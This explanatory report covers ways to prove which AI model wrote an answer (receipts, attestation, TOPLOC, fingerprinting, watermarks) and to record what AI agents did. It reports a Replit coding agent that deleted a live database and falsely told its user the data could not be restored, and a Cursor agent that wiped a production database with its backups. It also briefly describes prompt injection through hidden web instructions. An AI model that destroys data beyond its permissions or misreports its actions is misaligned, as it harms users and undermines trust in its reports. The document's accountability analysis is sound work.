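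She would also need the shop to act quickly if it used RedPill, which issues similar receipts. NanoGPT, which resells access to RedPill, warns that the receipts were gone within a day in its tests. It also warns that nobody can verify a streamed reply that was cut off, because the receipt covers the whole stream. The checkpoints in *AEX* would solve the problem of interrupted streams.

EigenAI, a service from Eigen Labs, signs the model's name, the prompt and the reply. The example in EigenCloud's *Verify Signature* joins the three without a separator. If the live service does the same, its signature cannot show where the prompt ends and the reply begins. A customer could then end her prompt with "Yes, you can have a full refund within 60 days" and later present those words as the start of the chatbot's reply. Hashing the prompt and the reply separately prevents this.

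The model in that example is gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for anyone to run. A valid signature would show that EigenAI had vouched for the reply, but OpenAI would not have signed it.

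## Proving which model produced an answer

A signed receipt can name a model, but as *AEX* concedes, the signature does not prove which weights ran. This matters more to the developer of the named model than to the refund customer. If a reseller charges the shop for a leading developer's model but runs a cheaper one and signs the leading model's name, people will blame the developer for the cheaper model's answers. If such swaps are common, a developer can also disown its own model's answers by blaming a swap.

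### Services that may not sell what they advertise

Businesses usually reach a model through an API, a connection that lets their software send prompts and receive answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers do not offer it. The study found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services.

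Researchers tested eight models from each of three popular services in late 2025 and compared them with the official versions. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.82% right, while the services' versions got about 37%. The largest gap was 47.21 percentage points. Eleven of the 24 combinations of service and model failed an identity test. In another three, the model's name matched but its answers were unusually far from the official model's. What two services offered as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one of them charged the full GPT-5 price for it.

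These figures are weak evidence about the other 14 services, and a failed test doesn't always prove fraud. In four of the 11 failures, the test pointed to a newer or larger model from the same family, which a provider trying to cut costs would have little reason to run. A provider can also run the right model and still deliver much worse performance. The largest performance gap was on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed the identity test at all three services. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model but cut back the reasoning it does before answering.

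People who run open models on their own computers have a related problem. Developers may sign the original weights, but users typically download a smaller version that someone else made by storing each number less precisely. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of these files. None included enough information for an outsider to recreate a file exactly from its source. After supplying two missing details for four of the collections, the researchers recreated seven of eight files bit for bit. Better record-keeping would apparently solve much of this problem.

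### Evidence from the provider's machines

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When the program starts, the hardware measures the software and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An outsider then compares this measurement with the one they expected. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the outsider checks two signed reports, one covering the software on the main processor and one from the NVIDIA chips that run the model.

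The measurement covers the software loaded at launch, so it identifies the model only if that software checks the hash of the weights before using them. A developer that keeps its weights secret could still publish their hash. Outsiders could then confirm that the same model answered in March and in November, without learning anything else about it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the method causes a slowdown of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion.

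The main weakness is physical access to the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue disclosed the TEE.fail attack. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes how an attacker who has compromised the operating system places a cheap device between a memory chip and its slot. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker can extract the keys that sign the hardware's reports and then run AI models without any of the protections. Intel (2025) replied that physical attacks of this type were already outside the scope of its protections.

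That position is reasonable if the worry is a remote hacker. It is much less reassuring when the AI company is the suspect, because the company may own the machine. Attestation would be more convincing if an independent data center held the hardware and the AI company could not open it.

A provider can instead save a trace of the model's calculations for someone else with the same weights to check. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before choosing each token, a model computes a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, save a small part of this list:

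1. Every 32 tokens, the provider finds the 128 largest numbers in the list and notes their positions.
2. It finds a polynomial P for which `P(position mod m) = value` for all 128 numbers. It picks m so that no two positions leave the same remainder.
3. It saves m and the polynomial's 128 coefficients, which take up 258 bytes.
4. The checker runs the model over the finished text, finds the 128 largest numbers again, and compares them with the values that P gives.

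The comparison has to allow for small differences, because chips that add the same numbers in different orders round differently. Computers store each number as an exponent, which sets its rough size, and a string of digits. TOPLOC rejects a trace if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much where the exponents match. It made no errors in the tests. Honest runs on different chips and software never produced more than 28 exponent mismatches. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125.

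Checking is fast because the checker can process the whole text at once instead of one token at a time. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes training a model with the help of untrusted computers, reports that checking with TOPLOC was up to 100 times faster than generating the text. The project could also check batches at random and penalize cheats, so the computers' owners had a reason to be honest every time.

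But a dishonest provider can use the same shortcut by having a cheap model write the answer, then running the expensive model once over the finished text and saving a valid trace. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC cannot detect this. A valid trace therefore shows that the named model processed the text, but not that it wrote it, which is what a developer disowning the text would dispute. TOPLOC may also miss small changes to the prompt or the weights, and *TensorCommitments* (2026) criticizes it for checking only one layer of the model.

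Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, proposes recording something closer to the content of the model's calculations. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which correspond to recognizable ideas. At each token, the provider records the 32 most active features. It puts these records in a Merkle tree, the structure that public logs use, and sends the root with the answer. Only then does the verifier choose random positions and ask the provider to reveal the features there. The verifier calculates roughly:

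`score = average of |revealed value − expected value| ÷ normal variation`

A high score suggests that another model produced the features. The order of the steps matters because in an earlier method, SVIP, the verifier asks for evidence after the provider has answered, so a dishonest provider can use a cheaper model for users and the real one for the verifier. All 11 substitutes that Liu tried against a version of SVIP went undetected. The new method caught all 17 that Liu tried against it, including some trained to imitate the real model. On the smallest model tested, the cutoff was 1.509, and the substitute that came closest to passing scored 4.19. Recording the features added at most 2.1% to the running time when the computer handled 32 requests together, but 18.5% when it handled one.

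Liu tested models of up to 9 billion parameters and used synthetic examples of honest behavior, so it is unclear how often ordinary conversations would cause false alarms. A provider could also run both models, show the user the cheap model's answer and record the expensive model's features. This costs about as much as honestly providing the expensive model's answer, so the provider would not profit from cheating. But the cost would not deter a company with another reason to misreport which model wrote an answer.

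Zero-knowledge proofs could rule out these tricks. The company first publishes a commitment to its weights. With each answer, it then provides a mathematical proof that those weights turn this prompt into this output, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. These proofs take a long time to compute. According to Ong and colleagues, zkLLM, a system from 2024, needs roughly a quarter of an hour to prove one computation by a model with 13 billion parameters. They estimate that proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take 23 days. That estimate may be too high, because it assumes a separate proof for every token, while a model can process a finished text in one pass. Still, Liu put the computation needed for this kind of proof at 1,000 to 10,000 times that of running the model.

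No chatbot could work at that speed. But a company could commit to its weights in advance, save each conversation, and produce a proof only when someone disputed an answer. Fifteen minutes, or even a few weeks, is not long in a lawsuit. The leading models probably have far more than 13 billion parameters, though, so proving their answers would take much longer.

### Evidence from questioning the service

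Outsiders often have no access to the provider's machines, but they can send the service prompts and study the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard statistical problem, which is to decide whether two sets of samples come from the same source. The tester collects answers from a trusted copy of the model and from the service, using the same prompts, and calculates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

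`MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]`

Here a and a′ are two answers from the trusted copy, b and b′ are two answers from the service, and E means the average over many pairs. The function k counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 20 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If the service runs the same model, an answer from the copy and one from the service should also match at about 20 positions, and the distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 20 = 0. If they match at only 12, the distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 12 = 16.

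Some distance between the two groups of answers will appear by chance, so the tester can shuffle the answers between the groups many times and see how often the shuffled groups are as far apart as the real ones. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of 10 answers to each, each at most 50 tokens long. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had compressed or watermarked the model. In the summer of 2024, the team tested 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

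A difference does not show what the provider changed, or whether the change was dishonest. The test can flag a provider for adding a watermark, perhaps to make its output easier to trace. It can also miss a provider that swaps models only some of the time. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, simulated services that sent 10% of requests to another model. With 200 requests, an adapted version of model equality testing detected none of these services.

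API-TAIL uses a local copy of the advertised model to score how unlikely that model would be to write each answer. Honest providers use different settings, which can shift the scores of a whole batch, so the tester corrects for this and then counts the answers that still score more than three standard deviations above the model's normal output. In 13 of 16 test scenarios, this detected a provider swapping in another model for 10% of answers at least 69% of the time, for less than $0.16 in fees per audit. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% across 26 honest services. But in one realistic scenario, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, API-TAIL detected none of the 10% swaps and only 7% of the 25% swaps. It also requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it to check a service that claims to run GPT-6.

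Fingerprinting works without access to a model's weights. The tester asks questions that different models tend to answer differently and compares the answers with those of known models. LLMmap, the tool used for the identity tests on shadow APIs, can distinguish 42 model versions with eight specially written prompts. Zhang and colleagues checked it on six services they had built, three that ran the model they claimed to run and three that swapped in another. LLMmap wrongly reported a swap 3% of the time when there was none, and missed 5% of real swaps. Model equality testing missed 18.67% of swaps on the same services.

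A provider might recognize LLMmap's unusual prompts and send only those to the real model. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, avoids this by asking ordinary questions with one-word answers, such as "name a random number between 1 and 100". Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each favors different answers. Bruckner asked 165 models for numbers, letters, colors, animals and other words in four languages, usually 30 times each, for less than $35 in total. When the test was set so that false alarms and missed swaps were equally common, each happened 7.3% of the time. A shorter version with about 120 questions had an error rate of 10.6%. Bruckner had to leave out models that always reason before they answer, including some of the most advanced ones.

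An error rate of 7.3% is low enough for deciding which services to investigate, but too high for accusing one of fraud. If 50 out of 1,000 services cheated, the test would catch about 46 of them but also flag about 69 of the 950 honest services, so most of the services it flagged would be innocent. A dishonest provider can also train a model to pass the test. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) showed that providers can cheaply tune a weak model to pass as a stronger one.

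These tests also describe the service only at the time of the test. If a customer disputes an answer from June, a test in December can't show which model wrote it. Regular monitoring would help. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a way to detect changes by repeatedly asking for a single token and comparing the probabilities the service reports. A public archive of such checks could show that a service changed its model in May, though it could not identify the model behind a particular answer.

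### Evidence from the output itself

A watermark is a pattern that the developer adds to the text as the model writes it. In a well-known method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and makes the model somewhat more likely to choose green ones. Readers notice nothing. A detector that knows how the software makes the division counts the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, the detector calculates:

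`z = (G − T/2) ÷ √(T/4)`

T is the number of tokens and G is the number of green ones. In a 200-token text without a watermark, about 100 should be green. If 140 are green, z is about 5.7, and the odds of getting that many by chance are less than one in 100 million.

The evidence weakens as people edit the text. If someone rewords two-thirds of it, the 40 extra green tokens might fall to about 13 and the score to about 1.9, which roughly 3% of ordinary texts would reach by chance. Short texts also provide weak evidence. The chatbot's promise, "Yes, you can have a full refund within 60 days", has ten words. If each is one token, all ten would be green by chance once in 1,024 times, so a shop that answers thousands of questions a day would see many such coincidences.

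People can also forge a watermark. Someone who collects enough watermarked text can estimate which tokens the software favors and write a new text full of them. An easier method is to insert one defamatory sentence into a long, harmless article that the model wrote. The article would still get a high score, and the developer might take the blame for a sentence its model never wrote.

This second trick works because watermarks are designed to survive small edits. Otherwise, anyone could remove one by changing a few words. But a watermark that survives edits can't prove the exact wording. If the refund customer changed "60 days" to "90 days" in a long reply, the watermark score would hardly change, whereas a digital signature would no longer verify. Watermarks are therefore better suited to labeling laws, which depend on whether AI made something, than to disputes over what it said.

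The "ellipse" signature, which researchers presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, requires no one to add anything. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* relies on a side effect of how nearly all language models work. Just before a model produces the scores for its next token, it rescales a list of d numbers so that the list, treated as a point in d-dimensional space, lies on a sphere. It then stretches, shifts and rotates the result:

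`scores = W(γ ⊙ x + β), where the length of x is 1`

W, γ and β are fixed parts of the model, and ⊙ means multiplying the two lists item by item. Stretching a circle of radius 1 by a factor of 3 horizontally and 2 vertically gives the ellipse `x²/9 + y²/4 = 1`. A language model does the same in thousands of dimensions, and each model has its own ellipse. To test an output, the verifier reverses the stretching and shifting and checks whether the result has length 1.

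In tests on four open models, the right model's ellipse was closer to the output than any other model's by several orders of magnitude. The method could also distinguish a finished model from a version saved shortly before the end of its training. It needs only one token position, far fewer than a watermark.

Every known method of forging this signature requires working out the ellipse from the model's outputs. That takes about d²/2 samples, or 33.6 million for a typical model with 70 billion parameters, which could have cost more than $16 million at OpenAI's prices in September 2025. Calculating the ellipse then takes time proportional to d⁶. The researchers estimate that this would take thousands of years, but they extrapolated from ellipses of at most 256 dimensions and warn readers not to take the estimate too literally. They have not proved that no faster method exists, so this protection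 is weaker than a digital signature's.

The practical problems are more serious. The verifier needs the probabilities that the model gave to thousands of possible next tokens, but chat apps show only the text, so the refund customer would have nothing to test. In 2025 OpenAI was the only major company to provide these probabilities, and only for a few models. The verifier also needs the secret ellipse, and anyone who has it can forge outputs, so the researchers suggest giving it to a trusted third party.

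Someone could also splice genuine outputs into a promise the model never made. For example, they could combine the probabilities from a reply in which "60" was the most likely next token with those from another in which "days" was. Each set of probabilities would still pass the ellipse test. To detect the splice, the third party could look for the pieces in a database of everything the model had produced. It could also check each set of probabilities against the text before it, because the probabilities reveal a good deal about that text. If the database were complete and trustworthy, though, a court might not need the ellipse.

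For images, video and audio, some companies attach signed metadata under a standard called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The metadata can state which tool made the file and how people have edited it since. The signature covers the exact file, so it reveals later changes. Missing metadata proves very little, because a screenshot creates a new file without it and many websites remove it from uploads. A valid C2PA record is good evidence of who signed the file but, like a signed receipt, it depends on the signer to name the right model.

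The most practical evidence today of which model produced a disputed chatbot answer would be a signed receipt from software that checks the hash of the model's weights. That software would run on attested hardware that the AI company cannot physically reach. Researchers auditing a service can accept less certainty because they can repeat their tests. Users will rarely run these checks themselves, so they depend on apps and independent testers to do it.

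| Evidence | A court, on one disputed answer | A researcher, on a service | A user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Strong if tied to a receipt and the company cannot reach the hardware | Strong if the weights' hash is public | Only if an app checks it |
| TOPLOC | Shows that the model processed the text, not that it wrote it | Good for open models | No |
| Feature traces | Too little testing so far | Promising for small open models | No |
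| Zero-knowledge proof | Very strong, but slow and costly | Feasible for smaller models | Only if an app checks it |
| Model equality testing and API-TAIL | Can support a claim of widespread swapping | Good and cheap, with a trusted copy | Only through published results |
| Fingerprinting | Weak | Good for choosing what to investigate | Only through published results |
| Watermark | Can suggest where a long text came from, but not its exact words | Useful for large collections of text | Only with a public detector |
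| Ellipse signature | Strong if someone saved the probabilities and a trusted expert has the ellipse | Good for open models | No |
| C2PA metadata | Good for an unaltered file | Good for an unaltered file | Yes, if the metadata survives |

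## Records of what AI agents do

Proof of which model wrote an answer can help settle a dispute over what the model said, but it is much less useful for explaining why an agent made a mistake. An agent is a model that takes actions through other software, such as buying a ticket or deleting a file. Before it acts, it may read dozens of web pages, run several programs and hand part of the job to another agent, and any of these steps can introduce the mistake.

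Several companies may also be involved. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies in *LAAF* and added two roles to those of developer and deployer: the integrator that supplies prompts and tools, and the people who oversee the system. They found that businesses routinely deploy language models without naming anyone accountable for them or keeping a traceable record of how they produced an output. Ansari (2026) adds in *Beyond Training* that any party may be dishonest. For example, a user can trick an agent, and a deployer can lie about which model it runs.

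### An agent buys the wrong ticket

Suppose a traveler tells a travel app's agent, "Get me to Portland next Friday for under $400." The agent buys a nonrefundable $310 ticket to Portland, Maine, but the traveler's meeting is in Portland, Oregon. The airline refuses a refund because it sold what the agent ordered.

At least four explanations are possible. The traveler may never have said which Portland. The app may have been set to buy the cheapest match without asking. The model may have ignored an earlier message that mentioned Oregon. Or the agent may have read a web page containing hidden instructions to book that flight, an attack called prompt injection. A signed receipt for the agent's final message, "Your trip to Portland is booked," would not show which of these happened.

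| Record | What it would show | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation, including any approval | Whether the traveler mentioned Oregon or accepted Maine | Traveler and app |
| The system prompt and settings in force that day | Whether the app let the agent guess, or buy without asking | App |
| The model's version and each command it produced | Where Maine first appeared | App and developer |
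| Every page and message the agent read | Whether outside text misled the agent | App, if it kept copies |
| The spending limits and permissions | Whether the agent exceeded its authority | Traveler and app |
| The order as it arrived | Whether anything changed on the way | Airline |

The pages an agent read are the easiest evidence to lose. A website can change its text within minutes, or show agents something it doesn't show people, so someone has to save a copy when the agent reads the page.

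Even with complete records, the blame may be shared. If the traveler wrote only "Portland" and the app had switched off confirmations, both contributed to the mistake, and somebody would still have to decide how to split the $310.

### Requests that agents sign

Websites have usually identified automated visitors by their internet address or by a name the visitor supplies. Anyone can copy the name, and customers of cloud companies often share or reuse addresses. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), an IETF draft by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, proposes that agents instead sign the requests they send over HTTP, the protocol browsers use to communicate with websites. This use of signatures is known as Web Bot Auth.

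The agent's software signs parts of each request with a secret key that belongs to the agent's provider, and includes a web address where the provider publishes the matching public key. The airline's server fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. A valid signature shows that whoever signed those parts of the request had the matching secret key. Meunier and Major stress that a valid signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorized the request.

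The signature may also be weak evidence of what the agent ordered. It has to cover the website's name or the full address of the page, along with details such as the expiry time, but it doesn't have to cover the order itself. If it covers only the website's name, it is valid for any order sent to that airline until it expires, which the draft recommends should be within 24 hours. The airline therefore couldn't use it to prove that the agent had asked for Maine, and a dishonest airline could attach it to an order that the agent never sent.

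An agent can prevent this by including a hash of the order in what it signs. The draft makes this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and a mandatory hash would force agents to hold back data they would otherwise send as they go. Those are good reasons not to require the hash for every request, but they don't justify omitting it from a purchase, since an order for a plane ticket is short.

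By August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cloudflare had put the scheme for signing agents' web requests into production, according to *Verify an AI Agent*. In an example from Castle, a company that detects bots, a request from OpenAI's agent gives chatgpt.com as its address and carries a signature that lasts an hour. Raman's *AWS Just Backed Signed Bot Traffic. Here's How HTTP Message Signatures Work* describes a preview version in Amazon's browser for agents. In May 2026, Google announced a fraud-detection service that accepts these signatures, according to AgentLair's *Web Bot Auth*. But Raman notes that other companies disguise their agents as human visitors, so an unsigned request may still come from an agent.

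When OpenAI runs the agent, chatgpt.com identifies both the developer and the deployer. If the travel app rents a model and runs its own agent, the signature would probably identify the app or the company that hosts its browser, so the airline couldn't tell from it which developer's model chose Maine.

### Permission to act

The airline may also want to know whether the traveler authorized the purchase. AgentLair, which sells a product for this purpose, points out that a signed request identifies the sender but not who agreed to what. A delegation credential, which is a signed statement of what one party allows another to do, addresses this gap.

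*Mandato* (2026) proposes checking each of an agent's actions against a credential of this kind, called a mandate. The traveler's mandate might allow one economy ticket to PDX, the airport in Portland, Oregon, next Friday for at most $400. Software between the agent and the airline would block an order for a ticket to PWM, the airport in Portland, Maine, whatever the model had read or concluded.

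This works only if the mandate is more precise than the traveler's request. If the model fills in the wrong airport code, the mandate will contain the mistake, and the company behind the app could then use the traveler's signature to blame the traveler. That would be much fairer if the app had displayed "Portland, Maine" in plain words before the traveler signed.

Agents can also delegate work to other agents. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a prototype in which the deployer signs a record of each output. The record names the deployer, includes a hash of the output and refers back to the agent that assigned the task. If the app's agent had asked another company's agent to search for fares, these records could show which agent first chose PWM. They would not show whether an output was safe or complied with anyone's rules.

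### Logs of actions

An action log lists what an agent did and in what order. For each action, *Mandato* records the time, the command, the mandate that applied, the result of each check and the outcome. It links the entries in a chain of hashes, as *AEX* does with the pieces of a streamed reply. The app therefore could not change the entry for the ticket without breaking the chain.

The app could still delete entries from the end of the chain. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for assistants that watch a user's screen, acknowledges that its check accepts a shortened log and even an empty one. *Mandato* guards against this by regularly combining entries in a Merkle tree and having an independent service time-stamp the root. The app could then remove entries undetected only if they were made since the last time-stamp.

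An agent might also act outside the logged system. *Proof of Execution* (2026) shows that a log will be complete if the logged gateway alone has the credentials needed to act. In the ticket case, only the gateway would hold the traveler's card details, so the agent would have no other way to pay.

Crashes can also leave gaps in the records. The software in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) saves each decision to allow or block a request before reporting it, and stops if saving fails. If an app loses its connection and resends a request, the software returns the original decision instead of recording a second one. Stopping is sensible when an agent is paying for travel, because the traveler can book later, but it could be dangerous if the agent were controlling medical equipment.

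Even a complete log doesn't let an outsider replay the model's choice. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) proposes tying an action's outcome to the state of the machine that produced it, but acknowledges that rerunning the model may produce a different output. Fixed rules are easier to audit. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), the agent proposes an action and a separate program applies a written policy to the recorded facts. An auditor can apply the same policy to the same facts and should get the same decision.

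### Recording a decision before acting on it

By the time the app writes its log, it may already know that the ticket was wrong. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, remove this opportunity by requiring a record before anyone acts. Their paper, from researchers at Ben-Gurion University and Google, sets out these steps:

1. The AI system returns an answer with a mathematical proof that the answer complies with published rules.
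2. Independent software, called a validator, checks the proof.
3. Whoever plans to rely on the answer commits the query, rules, answer, validator's version, time and proof to an append-only ledger.
4. They act on the answer, and reveal the proof only if there is an audit.

A simple commitment could take this form, where r is a long random number that the app keeps secret:

`c = SHA-256(r || query || rules || answer || version || time || proof)`

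Avni and colleagues claim four properties for their ledger. *Binding* means the app cannot later substitute a different answer, because the new answer would not match c. *Hiding* means people who read the ledger cannot learn the answer from c. *Temporal ordering* means the ledger shows when the app made the commitment relative to other events, so the app cannot invent one after the purchase. *Audit correctness* means an auditor who sees the contents can reliably determine whether they match the commitment and whether the proof is valid. According to the paper, these properties together provide non-repudiation of the decision, which neither a model's output nor a proof provides alone.

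Hiding could also let a dishonest app cheat by making one commitment to Oregon and another to Maine, then showing the auditor whichever looked better. The app could prevent this by putting c in the signed order, which would tie the purchase to a single commitment.

The method also requires rules that a computer can decide. "The destination is PDX and the price is at most $400" would work, but "the itinerary is sensible" would not. Avni and colleagues demonstrated the method on tax calculations, compliance by self-driving vehicles and the transparency of recommendations. It doesn't check whether the inputs are genuine, so a false price on a malicious page could still lead to a valid proof. The party relying on the answer makes the commitment. Here that is the travel app, so the ledger would make it hard for the app to disown the purchase but would not bind the developer.

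### Whom an agent's purchase binds

American law dealt with automated purchases long before language models existed. According to the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. A person and an electronic agent can also form one. "Electronic agent" covers any program that someone uses to act without human review, so it includes a simple reordering system as well as a language model.

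The official comments explain that the intention needed for a contract comes from programming and using the machine. They describe an electronic agent as a tool, and say that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They also discuss the possibility of programs that learn from experience, and leave it to courts to adapt the definition. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which includes the acts of their electronic agent.

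According to one comment on section 9, this rule keeps records from being ascribed to a machine instead of "the person operating or programing the machine". In 1999 one business often both programmed and operated the machine. Now the developer trains the model, the company behind the app configures the agent, and the traveler gives it a task. The Act does not rank the three. But section 14 concerns the parties to the contract, and the developer is not a party to the sale of a ticket. The airline would normally hold the traveler to the contract, or the app company if it bought the ticket in its own name.

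Under Section 10, someone who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can cancel the result if the agent gave them no chance to correct the error. They must also report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. The rule covers only human errors, so when the electronic agent makes the error, the parties usually have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

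Another rule in section 10 gives technical checks a direct legal effect. Suppose the app and the airline had agreed to sign and verify complete orders, and an order the app signed for PDX reached the airline as PWM. If the airline had skipped the check that would have revealed the change, the app could cancel the order.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL, 2025), addresses AI more directly. The commission adopted it in July 2024, but it has legal force only where a country enacts it. The parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute automated acts. Otherwise, the law attributes an act to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under the accompanying guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the act, taking into account who deployed the system, controlled its settings and benefited. In this purchase, that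 would probably be the traveler or the app, since the developer only supplied the model.

Under the Model Law, a party can't avoid attribution of a system's act just because the result was surprising. But an optional article prevents the other party from relying on an act that the system's user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. An airline that sells one seat to Maine at the usual fare has no reason to suspect a mistake, so the traveler would probably still be bound. If the agent had bought 40 seats for one named passenger, the airline should have noticed. This test would also fit the Hangzhou court's refusal to enforce a chatbot's promise of 100,000 yuan.

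Neither law decides whether the traveler or the app can recover the $310 from the developer. UNCITRAL's guide preserves any claim a user has against the system's provider, but the developer's terms may exclude that claim. California's AB 316 would stop the developer from blaming the model's autonomy. The guide also mentions operation logs among the information that other laws might require companies to disclose, but notes that contracting parties may be unable to get such information when a third party provides the system.

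### Two deleted databases

These contract rules help little when an agent destroys data. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database that the software investor Jason Lemkin was using. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin he could not restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version, but he recovered it himself. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on the data.

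Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly accepted that the company was at fault. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Replit then separated test databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes. Replit could hardly blame anyone else, since it supplied the agent and could change the agent's access to the databases.

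Responsibility was more divided when PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database in April 2026. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent deleted the database and its backups with a single command to Railway, the company that hosted them. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment, and the deletion took about nine seconds, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The disruption lasted 30 hours.

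Tom's Hardware reports in *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* that Crane blamed both the agent and Railway, whose system had erased the backups along with the database. Railway later recovered the data and extended its practice of waiting 48 hours before carrying out deletions, according to Tom's Hardware. Railway therefore took practical responsibility for its part of the failure, which is different from accepting legal liability for the loss.

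The agent's written "confession" is better evidence of what it did than of why. It may have been able to list the commands it had just run accurately, since they could still have been in its context. Its explanation of its motives deserves the same caution as Gemini's supposed admissions about Robby Starbuck. Railway's log would be stronger evidence of which command arrived and which credential authorized it.

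Nobody disputed that the agent had deleted the database, so a signed log would mainly have helped divide the blame among PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway. A credential that worked only in the test environment would have helped PocketOS more, because Railway's system would have rejected the deletion command.

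## What permanent records cost in privacy

Records that let people hold a company to its model's words also preserve what users told the model. The refund customer reveals little by showing her record, because she only asked about a coat. Other people ask chatbots about an illness, a debt or an affair. Leaving the question out of the receipt would hardly protect them, since the answer usually reveals it. Anyone who reads "If you miss a dose of your HIV medication" can guess what the user asked.

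A signature also makes a leak more damaging. If a stranger posts a screenshot of someone's chat, the victim can call it a fake, and many people will believe them because screenshots are easy to forge. The victim loses this defense if the chat carries the company's signature. The signature doesn't prove who was typing, but a long conversation often includes details that can identify the user, such as a name, an employer or a street.

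### The case for deniable conversations

Cryptographers had this argument about email and instant messages long before chatbots. Borisov, Goldberg and Brewer (2004), in *Off-the-Record Communication, or, Why Not To Use PGP*, objected to software that encrypts private messages and signs them. Suppose Alice sends Bob a confidential message, signed so that he knows she wrote it. If someone later gets Bob's secret key, through a burglary or a subpoena, they can read her old messages and use her signatures to prove to anyone that she sent them. If she and Bob had talked in person, the only evidence would be Bob's word.

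Borisov and colleagues wanted online conversations to have deniability, meaning that neither party can later prove to outsiders what was said. In their protocol, Alice and Bob each choose a secret number, a and b, and exchange the values g^a and g^b, calculated with a very large prime. Each can then work out the same shared secret, which an eavesdropper in practice cannot:

`(g^b)^a = (g^a)^b = g^(ab)`

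Alice and Bob use this secret to encrypt their messages and to compute a short code for each one. Only the two of them can make the code, so Bob knows that Alice wrote any message he didn't write himself, but he can't use the code to prove this to anyone else because he could have made it. Borisov and colleagues wanted this property, although it would make a shared password useless to the refund customer in court. Alice and Bob also replace the secret numbers often and delete the old ones, after which even they cannot decrypt the earlier messages.

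Email became hard to disown by accident. Mail services sign outgoing messages using a system called DKIM, so that the receiving service can recognize forged spam. The signature is needed for only a few hours, but it stays in the mailbox for years. The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in *Ok Google*, a 2020 post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, that these lasting signatures help thieves and blackmailers prove that stolen mail is real. In 2016, WikiLeaks published emails stolen from John Podesta, the chair of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and displayed the result of the signature check beside each one as proof. ProPublica and the Associated Press later used DKIM to verify other emails in the news.

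Green proposes that mail services change their signing keys every few weeks and then publish the old secret keys. Anyone could then forge an old email, so an old signature would prove nothing. In *DKIM*, diziet (2023) released a program that changes and publishes keys this way for people who run their own mail servers. In *KeyForge*, Specter, Park and Green designed signatures to become forgeable with time.

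This argument is strongest for conversations between private people. A company that sells answers to millions of customers has a much weaker claim to speak off the record, and the press's use of DKIM shows that lasting proof can serve the public. But the chatbot's user is in Alice's position, and the same signature covers the user's messages as well as the chatbot's.

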